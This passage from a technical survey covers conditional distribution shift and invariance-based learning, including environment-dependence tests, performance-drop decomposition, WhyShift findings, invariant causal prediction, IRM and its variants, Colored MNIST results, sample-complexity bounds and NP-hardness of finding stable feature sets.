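$$P_e(Y \mid C) = \int P(Y \mid C, U)\,P_e(U \mid C)\,dU.$$

If $P_e(U \mid C)$ differs between environments, the left-hand side generally does too. In Zuo and Wang's running example, $Y = C_1 + C_2$ plus noise, and $C_1$ is unobserved. When the mean of $C_1$ rises by $\delta$, the average response at any value of $C_2$ also rises by $\delta$. The relation between $Y$ and $C_2$ is therefore unstable, even though $C_2$ causes $Y$.

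The example also has a feature $X$, equal to $C_1 - C_2$ plus noise, which doesn't affect $Y$ but contains information about the missing $C_1$. If all the variances are 1, the average response at given values of $C_2$ and $X$ rises by only $\delta/2$. If the change is extra noise in $X$ instead, $P(Y \mid C_2)$ stays the same but $P(Y \mid C_2, X)$ changes, so neither set of features is stable under both changes.

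Unmeasured causes can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, a hidden variable whose mean differs between environments influences both the feature and the response. The response rises with the feature within every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards.

A combination of features can be stable even when the features themselves are not. In a toy model from *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025), the correlation between $Y$ and another variable $Z$ changes with the environment. The features are $X_1 = Z$ plus noise and $X_2 = Y - Z$ plus noise. Each has an unstable relation to $Y$, and so does the pair. In the sum $X_1 + X_2$, the $Z$ cancels, leaving $Y$ plus noise, and the distribution of $Y$ given this sum is the same in every environment.

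### Testing for dependence on the environment

In real data, a difference between environments can arise by chance. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes tests, for classifiers, of whether such a difference is more than chance.

1. Pool the environments and fit a model that predicts $Y$ from $A$.
2. Subtract the predictions from the responses to get residuals.
3. Test whether the residuals depend on $E$. The simplest version compares the mean residual across environments with an F-test. Another, called TRAM-GCM, also predicts $E$ from $A$ and tests whether the product of the two kinds of residual averages zero.

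Both versions can miss an unstable correlation completely. In the two-bit example with $A = \{V\}$ and equal amounts of data from the two training environments, the pooled model predicts 0.85 when $V=1$ and 0.15 when $V=0$. The true rates in the first environment are 0.9 and 0.1, so the average residual is $+0.05$ for the half of the records with $V=1$ and $-0.05$ for the half with $V=0$. The signs are reversed in the second environment. The mean residual is therefore zero in both environments, and no amount of data would help either test. Comparing the environments separately at $V=1$ and at $V=0$ avoids the problem.

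False alarms are also a problem. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, compared five designs on simulated data with ten features, five environments and 2,000 samples. Patel measured false alarms by testing the true causes of $Y$, whose relation to $Y$ was the same in every environment by construction. A correct test would reject that set 5% of the time. The table shows the range of false-alarm rates across three kinds of simulated mechanism for four of the designs.

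| Design | False alarms | Detects a missing cause | Detects an added effect of $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group samples by the pooled prediction | 24–50% | 98% | 81% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 97–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flexible model, no grouping | 2–16% | 100% | 86% |
| Flexible model, grouping by features | 6–9% | 100% | 28% |

The generalised covariance measure, on which TRAM-GCM builds, rejected nearly everything, so its perfect detection rates mean little. It requires an estimate of the probability of each environment given the features, and it becomes unreliable when environments differ so strongly that the features almost determine the environment. Grouping samples by the pooled prediction also fails, because samples with the same prediction can have very different features.

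Patel prefers the last design, which groups samples with similar features and shuffles the environment labels within each group to see how large a difference chance would produce. Its false-alarm rates are close to 5%, but it detected an added feature that was an effect of $Y$ only 28% of the time. Such features cause the trouble in the two-bit example, so passing this test is weak evidence that a set of features is stable. The ungrouped version detected far more, but its false-alarm rate was 16% for one mechanism. A better test can't entirely remove this trade-off between detection and false alarms, because no nonparametric test of conditional independence is valid for every distribution.

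If $Y$ is independent of $E$ given $A$, then it is also true that once we know $A$, learning $Y$ doesn't help us guess the environment. In the two-bit example, a record with $V=1$ is equally likely to come from either training environment. Learning that $Y=1$ raises the probability that it came from the first to 0.53, and learning that $Y=0$ lowers it to 0.33. With $S$ in place of $V$, the probability stays at one half for either value of $Y$. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) describes a related method by Hu and Lei, which scores how likely it is that a sample from one environment came from the other.

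### Comparing models from each environment

A cruder check is to compute each feature's correlation with $Y$ in every environment and look at the range. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the median of these ranges over the features to roughly measure how diverse a set of environments is. In the two-bit example, the correlation is 0.5 in every environment for $S$, and 0.8, 0.6 and $-0.8$ for $V$. But the correlation between grass and dogs also changes, from 0.8 in one album to about $-0.2$ in the other, even though $P(Y \mid S, V)$ stays the same. A wide range shows that relying on the feature alone would be unwise, but it doesn't show whether there is a conditional shift.

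Fitting a separate model in each environment and comparing the models uses all the features at once, but the models have to be flexible enough to fit the true relationship. In the omitted-term example, a linear model gives $V$ a slope of $2/3$ in one environment and $-2/3$ in the other, which looks exactly like conditional shift. Once both models include $S^2$, the slope of $V$ is zero in both environments.

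### Splitting a drop in performance

The tests above give only a yes or no answer. If a model loses nine points of accuracy in a new state, its user will also want to know how much of the loss comes from the change in $P(X)$ and how much from the change in $P(Y \mid X)$. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a way to calculate this.

Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the new one, and $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ the model's average loss in each on cases with features $x$. Comparing $R_P$ with $R_Q$ makes sense only for values of $x$ that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S_X$ (unrelated to the stable features $S$), whose density is proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. It is high only where both densities are high. The change in loss is then the sum of three differences:

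$$\underbrace{E_{S_X}[R_P] - E_P[R_P]}_{\text{change in } P(X)} \;+\; \underbrace{E_{S_X}[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{change in } P(Y \mid X)} \;+\; \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q] - E_{S_X}[R_Q]}_{\text{change in } P(X)}.$$

The first term is large if the new environment has more of the cases that were already hard in training. The third term is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training. Nobody can sample from $S_X$ directly, so the procedure reweights the existing data.

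1. Measure the model's average loss on held-out data from $P$ and on labelled data from $Q$.
2. Train a second classifier to tell from the features alone whether a record comes from $P$ or $Q$. Let $\pi(x)$ be its estimated probability of $Q$.
3. With equal numbers of records from each, weight every record from $P$ by $\pi(x)$ and every record from $Q$ by $1-\pi(x)$. Records that the classifier finds hard to place count most. (Unequal numbers need a small correction.)
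4. Compute the two weighted average losses and take the differences.

In the two-bit example, a model trained in the first environment follows $V$, and its error rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in the test environment. The shared distribution gives each of the four combinations of $S$ and $V$ a probability of one quarter. Under it, the model's error is 0.143 with the training environment's $P(Y \mid X)$ and 0.857 with the test environment's. The three terms are therefore 0.043, 0.714 and 0.043, so the change in $P(Y \mid X)$ accounts for 89% of the increase in error.

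In the omitted-term example, the linear model's error rose from 0.67 to 6. Because $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ are identical in this example, the middle term is zero and the whole increase counts as a change in $P(X)$. This is correct, but the noisy feature was still harmful, because the model failed by relying on it. The method also works with a chosen subset of features in place of $X$, and using $V$ alone would make the middle term nonzero.

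Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data with a known change between states. They trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who has a job, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed a substantial part of the drop to $P(Y \mid X)$, as expected when the features omit a cause of the response. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

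Two other tests changed the ages in the training data. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population, and most of its loss was in the third term. Training on more people of all ages raised the accuracy to 73%. When the training data had too many young people but still included older ones, the first term was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

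The method also showed why a popular remedy, DANN, had failed. DANN trains a neural network to learn internal features whose distributions in the old and new environments are hard to tell apart. On satellite images from later years and a different mix of regions, it was no more accurate than ordinary training. DANN had reduced the loss from changes in the distribution of the internal features, but increased the loss from changes in their relation to the response.

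An average can hide a group of people for whom the model has become much worse. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) test separately for each type of shift whether any subgroup above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen amount of accuracy. In simulations with 8,000 records from each environment, their test detected a conditional shift affecting one subgroup in 56% of trials, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard kernel tests.

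Singh and colleagues also studied a model of unplanned hospital readmissions that was trained at an academic hospital and moved to a safety-net hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of the patients. The analysis pointed to the number of emergency visits under both types of shift, but the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After Singh and colleagues corrected this discrepancy, the test for harm from a change in $P(X)$ was no longer significant, so the apparent difference in patients was partly a difference in data processing.

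### How common conditional shift is in tables

The largest body of evidence comes from the WhyShift benchmark, introduced in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Its five datasets cover income, health insurance, house moves, taxi rides and road accidents, and the environments are mostly different states or cities. Liu and colleagues trained 22 kinds of model with 200 settings each, more than 86,000 models in all. For each pair of environments, they applied the decomposition by Cai and colleagues to the best gradient-boosted tree model (XGBoost).

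They found 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87% of these, the change in $P(Y \mid X)$ accounted for over half of the fall, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. The seven pairs they studied most closely vary widely. The last column is the $R^2$ of a straight line, fitted across all the models, relating accuracy in the old environment to accuracy in the new one.

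| Task and environments | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to $P(Y \mid X)$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| House moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
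| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Earlier work, mostly on images, had found that models that are more accurate in the old environment are also more accurate in the new one. That held fairly well in the last two rows but poorly in the others, so choosing the best model by its accuracy in the old environment is much less dependable under conditional shift.

The ranking of methods also changed from row to row, and even between different targets for models trained in the same place. Tree ensembles did well in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy as other models in a new environment, so their advantage may only come from fitting the original data better. Distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst case among distributions close to the training data, was competitive in three settings and weak in the rest. Methods that reweight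 the samples, including a stable-learning method called DWR, showed no clear gain over plain XGBoost. Tuning hyperparameters on a small labelled sample from the new environment helped both the robust methods and the tree ensembles. Anyone claiming that one method is the most robust therefore needs to specify the type of shift.

Liu and colleagues also located the conditional shift between California and Puerto Rico. They fitted one income model to each place, weighting both towards the shared distribution, and then fitted a small decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. The difference was largest for college-educated people in occupations such as management, business and education. Adding 250 labelled records from this group improved accuracy more than adding 250 random ones from Puerto Rico.

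The occupations suggested that language might matter, so Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency from the census. This raised XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.8% to 79.7%, almost as high as in California. The same feature made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota. English proficiency seems to have been one of the unmeasured causes in Puerto Rico but not in South Dakota.

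*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) is a later version of the same study, expanded to cover eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Conditional shift is still the most common type, and the robust methods still do no better than ordinary ones. Choices such as the underlying model class mattered more than the set of distributions that a robust method guards against. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 pairs from three census datasets and attributes conditional shifts in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders.

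The same paper argues that covariate shift is the usual problem for images, because people label the same image consistently wherever it comes from. The 169 pairs all had large falls in accuracy, and the original five datasets were about economics and traffic, so the 87% figure gives little evidence about smaller falls or about medicine.

### When the comparison is weak or impossible

With a single environment, $E$ never varies, so every set of features passes the test. In the first training environment of the two-bit example, $V$ looks like the better feature. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with normally distributed data, it can be impossible to identify the stable part even with unlimited data if the environments don't differ in how the noisy features relate to the stable ones. A few environments that differ in this way can therefore reveal more than many similar ones.

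The amount of data needed grows quickly as the environments become more alike. A standard test with 80% power needs about 200 records from each environment to distinguish 90% agreement between $V$ and $Y$ from 80%, and about 15,000 to distinguish 90% from 89%. If $V$ had agreed with $Y$ exactly 90% of the time in both training environments, no test on them could have shown that agreement would later fall to 10%.

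Environments that differ a lot may share few cases. If one hospital treats only children and another only adults, their data can't show whether a child or an adult with given results would have the same risk at both. Patel points out that invariance is meaningful only where the environments overlap. Similarly, when a model fails on people unlike any in its training data, the decomposition counts the loss in its third term, as a change in $P(X)$, although $P(Y \mid X)$ may also differ for them.

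All these methods also need responses from the new environment, which often arrive late or never. Many organisations monitor only the features of incoming data, but Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that detecting a change in the features does not show its effect on the model. The same change can come from a new population or from a fault in the data pipeline. Leest and colleagues reproduce the change on older data with known responses and measure the model's performance there. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally gave better estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help.

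## Can data from several environments identify the stable features?

The check on $P(Y \mid A, E)$ requires a candidate set of features $A$. When nobody knows which features are stable, one option is to run the check on every possible set. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) built a method on this idea in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Later papers call the method invariant causal prediction, or ICP.

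### Testing every subset

ICP assumes that there is a set of features $S$ for which

$$Y^e = \mu + X_S^e\beta + \varepsilon^e$$

holds in every environment $e$, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$, which is independent of $X_S^e$. Everything else about the features can differ between environments, and the analyst doesn't need to know what changed or why. The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set if no unrecorded cause influences both them and $Y$, and if the changes between environments leave the mechanism that produces $Y$ alone.

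The method has three steps.

1. For every subset $A$ of the features, including the empty one, test at level $\alpha$ whether one regression on $A$, with one noise distribution, fits all the environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the features that belong to every subset kept, $\hat S = \bigcap_{A \text{ not rejected}} A$.

If the tests are valid, Peters and colleagues guarantee that

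$$P(\hat S \subseteq S) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

If the test on $S$ does not reject, then $S$ is one of the sets in the intersection, so $\hat S$ contains only features in $S$. A valid test wrongly rejects $S$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so this holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Errors in the other tests don't affect this guarantee, so we don't need to correct for multiple testing, even when we run thousands of tests.

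One version of the test compares both the mean and the variance of the pooled model's residuals across environments. In the two-bit example, $S$ agrees with $Y$ 75% of the time in every environment, while $V$ agrees 90% or 80% of the time. The problem with $V$ can't be detected from the residual means, but it can be detected from the variances, which are 0.09 in the first training environment and 0.16 in the second.

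But ICP still returns the empty set in this example. The sets $\{V\}$ and $\{S, V\}$ fail. The set $\{S\}$ passes, but so does the empty set, because $P(Y=1)$ is one half in both environments. The intersection of the passing sets is therefore empty, however much data there is. The guarantee still holds, since the empty set is a subset of $\{S\}$.

ICP can return $S$ only if the distribution of $Y$ differs between environments. Suppose that $S$ causes $Y$, and that $S=1$ in half the cases in the first environment and 80% in the second. Then $P(Y=1)$ rises from 0.5 to 0.65, so ICP rejects the empty set, and $\{S\}$ is the only set left.

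Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normally distributed noise, ICP finds all the direct causes of $Y$ if, for each feature, there is an environment in which an intervention acts on that feature alone. One intervention can be enough if it acts on a cause of $Y$ that all the other causes influence directly. In data on gene deletions, the activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the experiments with deletions than in those without, which rules out the empty set as the gene's set of direct causes. The difference was no longer significant after accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W.

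Real environments are rarely this informative. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that ICP easily returns the empty set when there are too few interventions. ICP is also slow because it tests every subset of the features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets or first discarding features with the lasso. Using the lasso lowers the guarantee to $1 - 2\alpha$, provided that it keeps all of $S$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

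### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP selects from a list of recorded features, which is little use for photographs, because no single pixel is a stable feature. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes learning the features instead. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the method, known as IRM, solves

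$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

In this two-level problem, the constraint requires one classifier $w$ to be the best one for $\Phi$ in every training environment, and the outer minimisation selects the most accurate pair of $\Phi$ and $w$ that meets this requirement. In the two-bit example, with all three variables coded as 1 and $-1$ and squared error as the loss, the best multiplier for $\Phi = V$ is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so no single $w$ is optimal in both. For $\Phi = S$, the best multiplier is 0.5 in both environments, so $S$ meets the constraint.

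Solving this exactly is impractical, because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. The paper therefore proposes a simpler version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and the first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second term, $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures how fast the loss in environment $e$ would change if all the predictions were scaled up or down slightly. If the loss is convex and the gradient is zero in every environment, then $w = 1$ is optimal in all of them. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up to bring the gradients closer to zero.

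In the two-bit example, ordinary training on $V$ alone gives the prediction $0.7V$. The gradient is $-0.14$ in the first environment, where the predictions should be larger, and $0.14$ in the second, where they should be smaller. Squaring the gradients keeps them from cancelling out. For the prediction $0.5S$, both gradients are zero.

A more obvious penalty would be the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment. The paper rejects it because it is discontinuous at the correct solution, where the representation gives a noisy feature zero weight. As that weight shrinks towards zero, the best classifier's own weight on the feature grows to offset it, so the penalty doesn't shrink as the representation approaches the correct one. The gradient penalty is smooth, but it is also zero for a model that always outputs zero, which only the first term can rule out.

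### Colored MNIST

The paper's main test, Colored MNIST, uses the MNIST handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but a random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so shape alone can predict the label with at most 75% accuracy. Each digit is red or green, and its colour agrees with the final label as often as $V$ agrees with $Y$ in the two-bit example, which is only 10% of the time in the test environment. The table shows the accuracies.

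| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM recovered most of the accuracy that the ordinary model had lost by relying on colour, although no one had specified colour as the problem. This result depended on the settings, which *Fishr* (2021) reports came from a random search over 50 trials. The search selected a penalty weight of about 91,000, applied after a warm-up of 190 steps.

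Success on this task did not carry over to every coloured version of it. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on a dataset with two colours for each label. In one design, the two colours appeared in a 60:40 ratio in the first environment and 40:60 in the second. IRM did no better than ordinary training in any of the tests, while a model trained on grey digits worked perfectly. IRM's result would be expected if the labels shared no colours, because each colour would then identify its label perfectly in every training environment, so requiring invariance would not rule out using colour.

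### Equalising the errors

Risk extrapolation, or REx, is a simpler relative of IRM that Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe it as a penalty on the variance of the losses:

$$\min_f \sum_e R^e(f) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big).$$

In the two-bit example, following $S$ gives an error rate of 25% in both training environments, whereas following $V$ gives 10% in one and 20% in the other. A large enough $\lambda$ therefore favours $S$.

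However, equal losses are a stronger requirement than a stable relation, and an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that this requirement can favor the wrong feature. Let $X_1$ have variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise with variance 1. The training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Predicting $Y$ from its cause, $X_1$, gives mean squared errors of 10 and 20 in the two environments. Predicting it from its effect, $X_2$, gives an error of 1 in both. The REx objective is therefore lower for $X_2$ at any $\lambda$, although the relation between $Y$ and $X_2$ could change in a new environment.

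ICP has trouble here too, because it requires the noise in $Y$ to have the same distribution in every environment. IRM requires only a stable average, and the gradient for $X_1$ is zero at any noise level. The IRM penalty also rules out every other predictor linear in $X_1$ and $X_2$, except the one that always outputs zero.

### How many environments are enough?

*Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, for linear models with $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant everywhere if there are more than

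$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

environments and they differ in sufficiently independent ways. With ten inputs, this means more than 7 environments at rank 5 and more than 19 at rank 1. The paper calls this result pessimistic, since two environments were enough for Colored MNIST.

Rosenfeld and colleagues give a more precise answer for a model in which the label is 1 or $-1$ and the features are normally distributed around means that depend on the label. The stable features have the same means in every environment, while the means of the $d_e$ noisy features vary. With a linear model and unlimited data, IRM finds the best stable predictor if the number of environments exceeds $d_e$. Otherwise, its solution relies on noisy features. Some predictor that uses only noisy features even has a lower training loss than the best stable one.

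Two unstable features can combine into one that looks stable in every observed environment. Suppose that $V_1$ has mean $Y$ in the first environment and mean 0 in the second, that $V_2$ does the reverse, and that both have variance 1. Their sum has mean $Y$ and variance 2 in both environments. The sign of the sum predicts $Y$ correctly 76% of the time in both, but only 8% of the time in a new environment where both features have mean $-Y$.

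A third training environment in which both means equal $Y$ would reveal that the sum is unstable. In general, a combination of noisy features looks stable only if its $d_e$ weights satisfy one equation per environment. By this count, two environments are enough to rule out a single noisy feature, such as the colour of a digit, but a photograph might have thousands of noisy features.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that even this many environments aren't enough. In high dimensions, almost all the data from an environment lie in a thin shell around its mean. A flexible model can therefore match the best stable predictor inside the shells of the training environments and an ordinary model everywhere else. Its penalised loss is nearly optimal because hardly any training data fall outside the shells. In an environment whose means are far enough away, its predictions match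 the ordinary model's in nearly all cases, and if the noisy correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. Similar results hold for REx and other variants.

This theorem shows that the objective allows such a model, but not that gradient descent would find one. The predictor in the proof is artificial, and a real network might well extend its stable rule beyond the shells. The linear result is more worrying because it concerns the solution of the objective itself.

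### Solutions that satisfy the penalty and still use the noisy feature

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would improve them, which is a much weaker condition than a stable $P(Y \mid \Phi)$. Kamath and colleagues showed that IRMv1 can miss simple invariances and do worse than ordinary training in a new environment. Adding more environments may not solve this problem.

The two-bit setup shows how this happens. Code the variables as 1 and $-1$ again, and consider predictors of the form $f = aS + bV$. Let $s$ be the correlation of $S$ with $Y$ and $v_e$ that of $V$ with $Y$ in environment $e$. For squared error, the gradient is zero when $E(f^2) = E(fY)$, or

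$$a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\,s\,v_e = as + b\,v_e.$$

For this to hold at two different values of $v_e$, the terms with $v_e$ must match, and so must the terms without it. This gives $b(2as - 1) = 0$ and $a^2 + b^2 = as$. The intended solution is $b = 0$ and $a = s$. But there is another:

$$a = \frac{1}{2s}, \qquad b^2 = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4s^2}.$$

It exists when $s$ is above 0.71, that is, when $S$ agrees with $Y$ more than about 85% of the time. In Colored MNIST, $S$ agrees with $Y$ only 75% of the time, so the problem doesn't arise. Suppose instead that $S$ agrees with $Y$ 90% of the time, and that $V$ agrees with $Y$ 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. The squared errors are then as follows.

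| Predictor | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable: $0.8S$ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Other zero-penalty solution: $0.63S + 0.33V$ | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary training: $0.69S + 0.25V$ | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

IRMv1 selects the second predictor over the first because both have zero penalty and the second has a lower training loss. In the test environment, the second predictor has a higher loss than the one from ordinary training. More environments of the same kind wouldn't help, because the solution does not depend on $v_e$. All three predictors have the same sign as $S$, so they classify cases equally well, but the second gives badly wrong probabilities when $V$ reverses.

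The full version of IRM, with no restriction on $w$, would reject this predictor because $P(Y \mid f)$ differs between the environments. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes another repair, called MRI, which conditions on the label instead of the output and requires the average output for a given label, $E(f \mid Y)$, to be the same in every environment. For $aS + bV$ and $Y=1$, this average is $as + bv_e$, which is constant across environments only if $b$ is zero.

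The paper compares the two methods by log loss on two versions of Colored MNIST. Always predicting one half gives a loss of 0.69. In the first version, IRMv1's test loss was also 0.69, so it had apparently learned nothing useful. MRI's best result was 0.64, compared with 0.58 for an oracle and 1.44 for ordinary training. In the second version, the oracle's loss was 0.24, which suggests that shape predicts the label about 94% of the time. With the better of two optimisers, IRMv1 had a lower training loss than the oracle (0.17 against 0.22) but a higher test loss (0.47). The calculation above predicts this pattern for a strong stable feature. MRI's test loss was 0.29.

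*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that, on two coloured datasets, another repair, iCaRL, performed nearly as well as a model trained on grey images. MRI's condition and these test results are both limited to settings where the digits keep the same distribution within each label. If that distribution changed between environments, $E(f \mid Y)$ could change even for a predictor that used only shape.

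Another approach returns to choosing among recorded features. In 2024, Gu and several co-authors introduced FAIR (focused adversarial invariance regularization), which trains a predictor against one opposing model per environment. Each opposing model receives only the features that the predictor uses and is trained to predict the predictor's errors in its own environment. If it can predict them, the relation between those features and $Y$ in that environment differs from the pooled one, and the training objective penalizes the predictor.

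In the two-bit example, an opponent cannot exploit a predictor that uses $S$ alone. A predictor that uses both $S$ and $V$ has nonzero average errors at given feature values in both environments. With $Y$ coded as 0 and 1, the mean square of these averages is only 0.0029, while adding $V$ reduces the squared error from 0.188 to 0.109. If the objective is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times this mean square, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 27 for the predictor that uses $S$ alone to have the lower objective. When environments differ only slightly, the penalty therefore has to be large, and estimating the differences takes a lot of data.

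FAIR looks for the most predictive stable set instead of an intersection, so in this example it can return $S$ where ICP returns nothing. For linear models, Gu and colleagues state that the condition for this to work is that every set containing a harmful feature has different regression coefficients in at least two environments. A feature is harmful here if it helps to predict what is left of $Y$ after using $S$. The two-bit example meets their condition.

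A feature's regression slope can stay the same across environments even when the mechanism that generates the feature changes. In an example from a 2025 paper, $Y$ has variance 1, and its effect $X_2$ is $cY$ plus noise with variance 1, where $c$ is 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other. The slope of $Y$ on $X_2$ is $c/(c^2+1)$, which equals 0.4 in both, so a comparison of slopes would class $X_2$ as stable even though $c$ differs by a factor of four. A test that compares residual variances would detect the change, because the residual variance falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

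### How different do the environments have to be?

Zhou and colleagues measure the diversity of a set of environments by a number $\gamma$. Let $\mu_{e,j}(s)$ be the average of the noisy feature $V_j$ in environment $e$ among cases with $S = s$. For each $s$, find the noisy feature whose average varies most between environments, and take the root mean square of these ranges:

$$\gamma = \sqrt{E\Big[\max_j \big(\max_e \mu_{e,j}(S) - \min_e \mu_{e,j}(S)\big)^2\Big]}.$$

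In the two-bit example, with values of 1 and $-1$, the average of $V$ given $S$ is $0.4S$ in the first training environment and $0.3S$ in the second, so $\gamma$ is 0.1. Replacing the second environment with one in which $V$ agrees with $Y$ only 10% of the time would raise $\gamma$ to 0.8.

Suppose that the data have $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are stable, and that there are $|\mathcal{E}|$ environments of equal size. Zhou and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed from each environment is around

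$$n^* = C\,\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}.$$

Specifying which $k$-dimensional part of the data is stable takes $k(d-k)$ values. With fewer than $n^*/2$ samples per environment, no method can reliably find that part, even with unlimited computing time. With more than $2n^*$, some method can, and its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Doubling the number of environments halves $n^*$, so the total number of samples needed stays the same, while doubling $\gamma$ cuts that total to a quarter.

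The theorem assumes a linear model, normally distributed data, and environments that differ only in how strongly the noisy features follow $Y$. It also assumes that the differences between environments expose every noisy direction, which requires at least $d - k + 1$ environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold. Zhou and colleagues' own simulations usually had 20 features, 4 of them stable, and only 4 environments, whereas the theorem would require 17. The sharp improvement they observed around a critical sample size therefore supports the formula only indirectly.

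They also ran Colored MNIST with different amounts of data. The table gives the accuracy in a new environment for $\gamma = 0.4$. "Colour suppression" gives the network the colours but trains it to discard them.

| Method | 500 training images | 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Colour suppression | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
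| Ordinary training | 69.0% | 90.0% |

These numbers aren't comparable with those from the original Colored MNIST, where random labels limit any model that uses only shape to 75%. The ordinary model did well here even in the new environment, so relying on colour reduced its accuracy much less. With more data, the gap between IRM and the grey-digit model shrank from 10 points to 2, as the theory predicts. But the gap for ordinary training also shrank, from 13 points to 3, so much of the improvement probably came from learning the digits better.

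More diverse environments helped both methods. With 2,000 images, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.8 increased accuracy on the worst combination of label and colour from 61% to 84% for IRM and from 54% to 76% for ordinary training. At $\gamma = 0$, colour relates to the label in the same way in every environment, so IRM's penalty cannot identify colour as unstable. IRM's seven-point lead there must come from something else, perhaps the penalty's regularising effect.

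### Can a computer find the stable features in reasonable time?

Even when the data contain the answer, finding it may take too long. Gu and colleagues studied a stripped-down version of the problem in which the analyst has unlimited data from two environments and a linear model. The task is only to say whether any set of features has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both. Checking a proposed set takes two regressions. Finding one, they prove, is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.)

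Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds, such as "$v_1$ is true or $v_2$ is false or $v_3$ is true". They turn any such list into two covariance matrices and two vectors of covariances with $Y$. A stable set of features exists exactly when some choice satisfies the list, so a fast method for finding stable sets would also solve 3SAT quickly. Finding a stable set remains hard even if each feature correlates with only a few others, if all the unstable sets are very unstable, or if the noise must have the same distribution in every environment, as in ICP.

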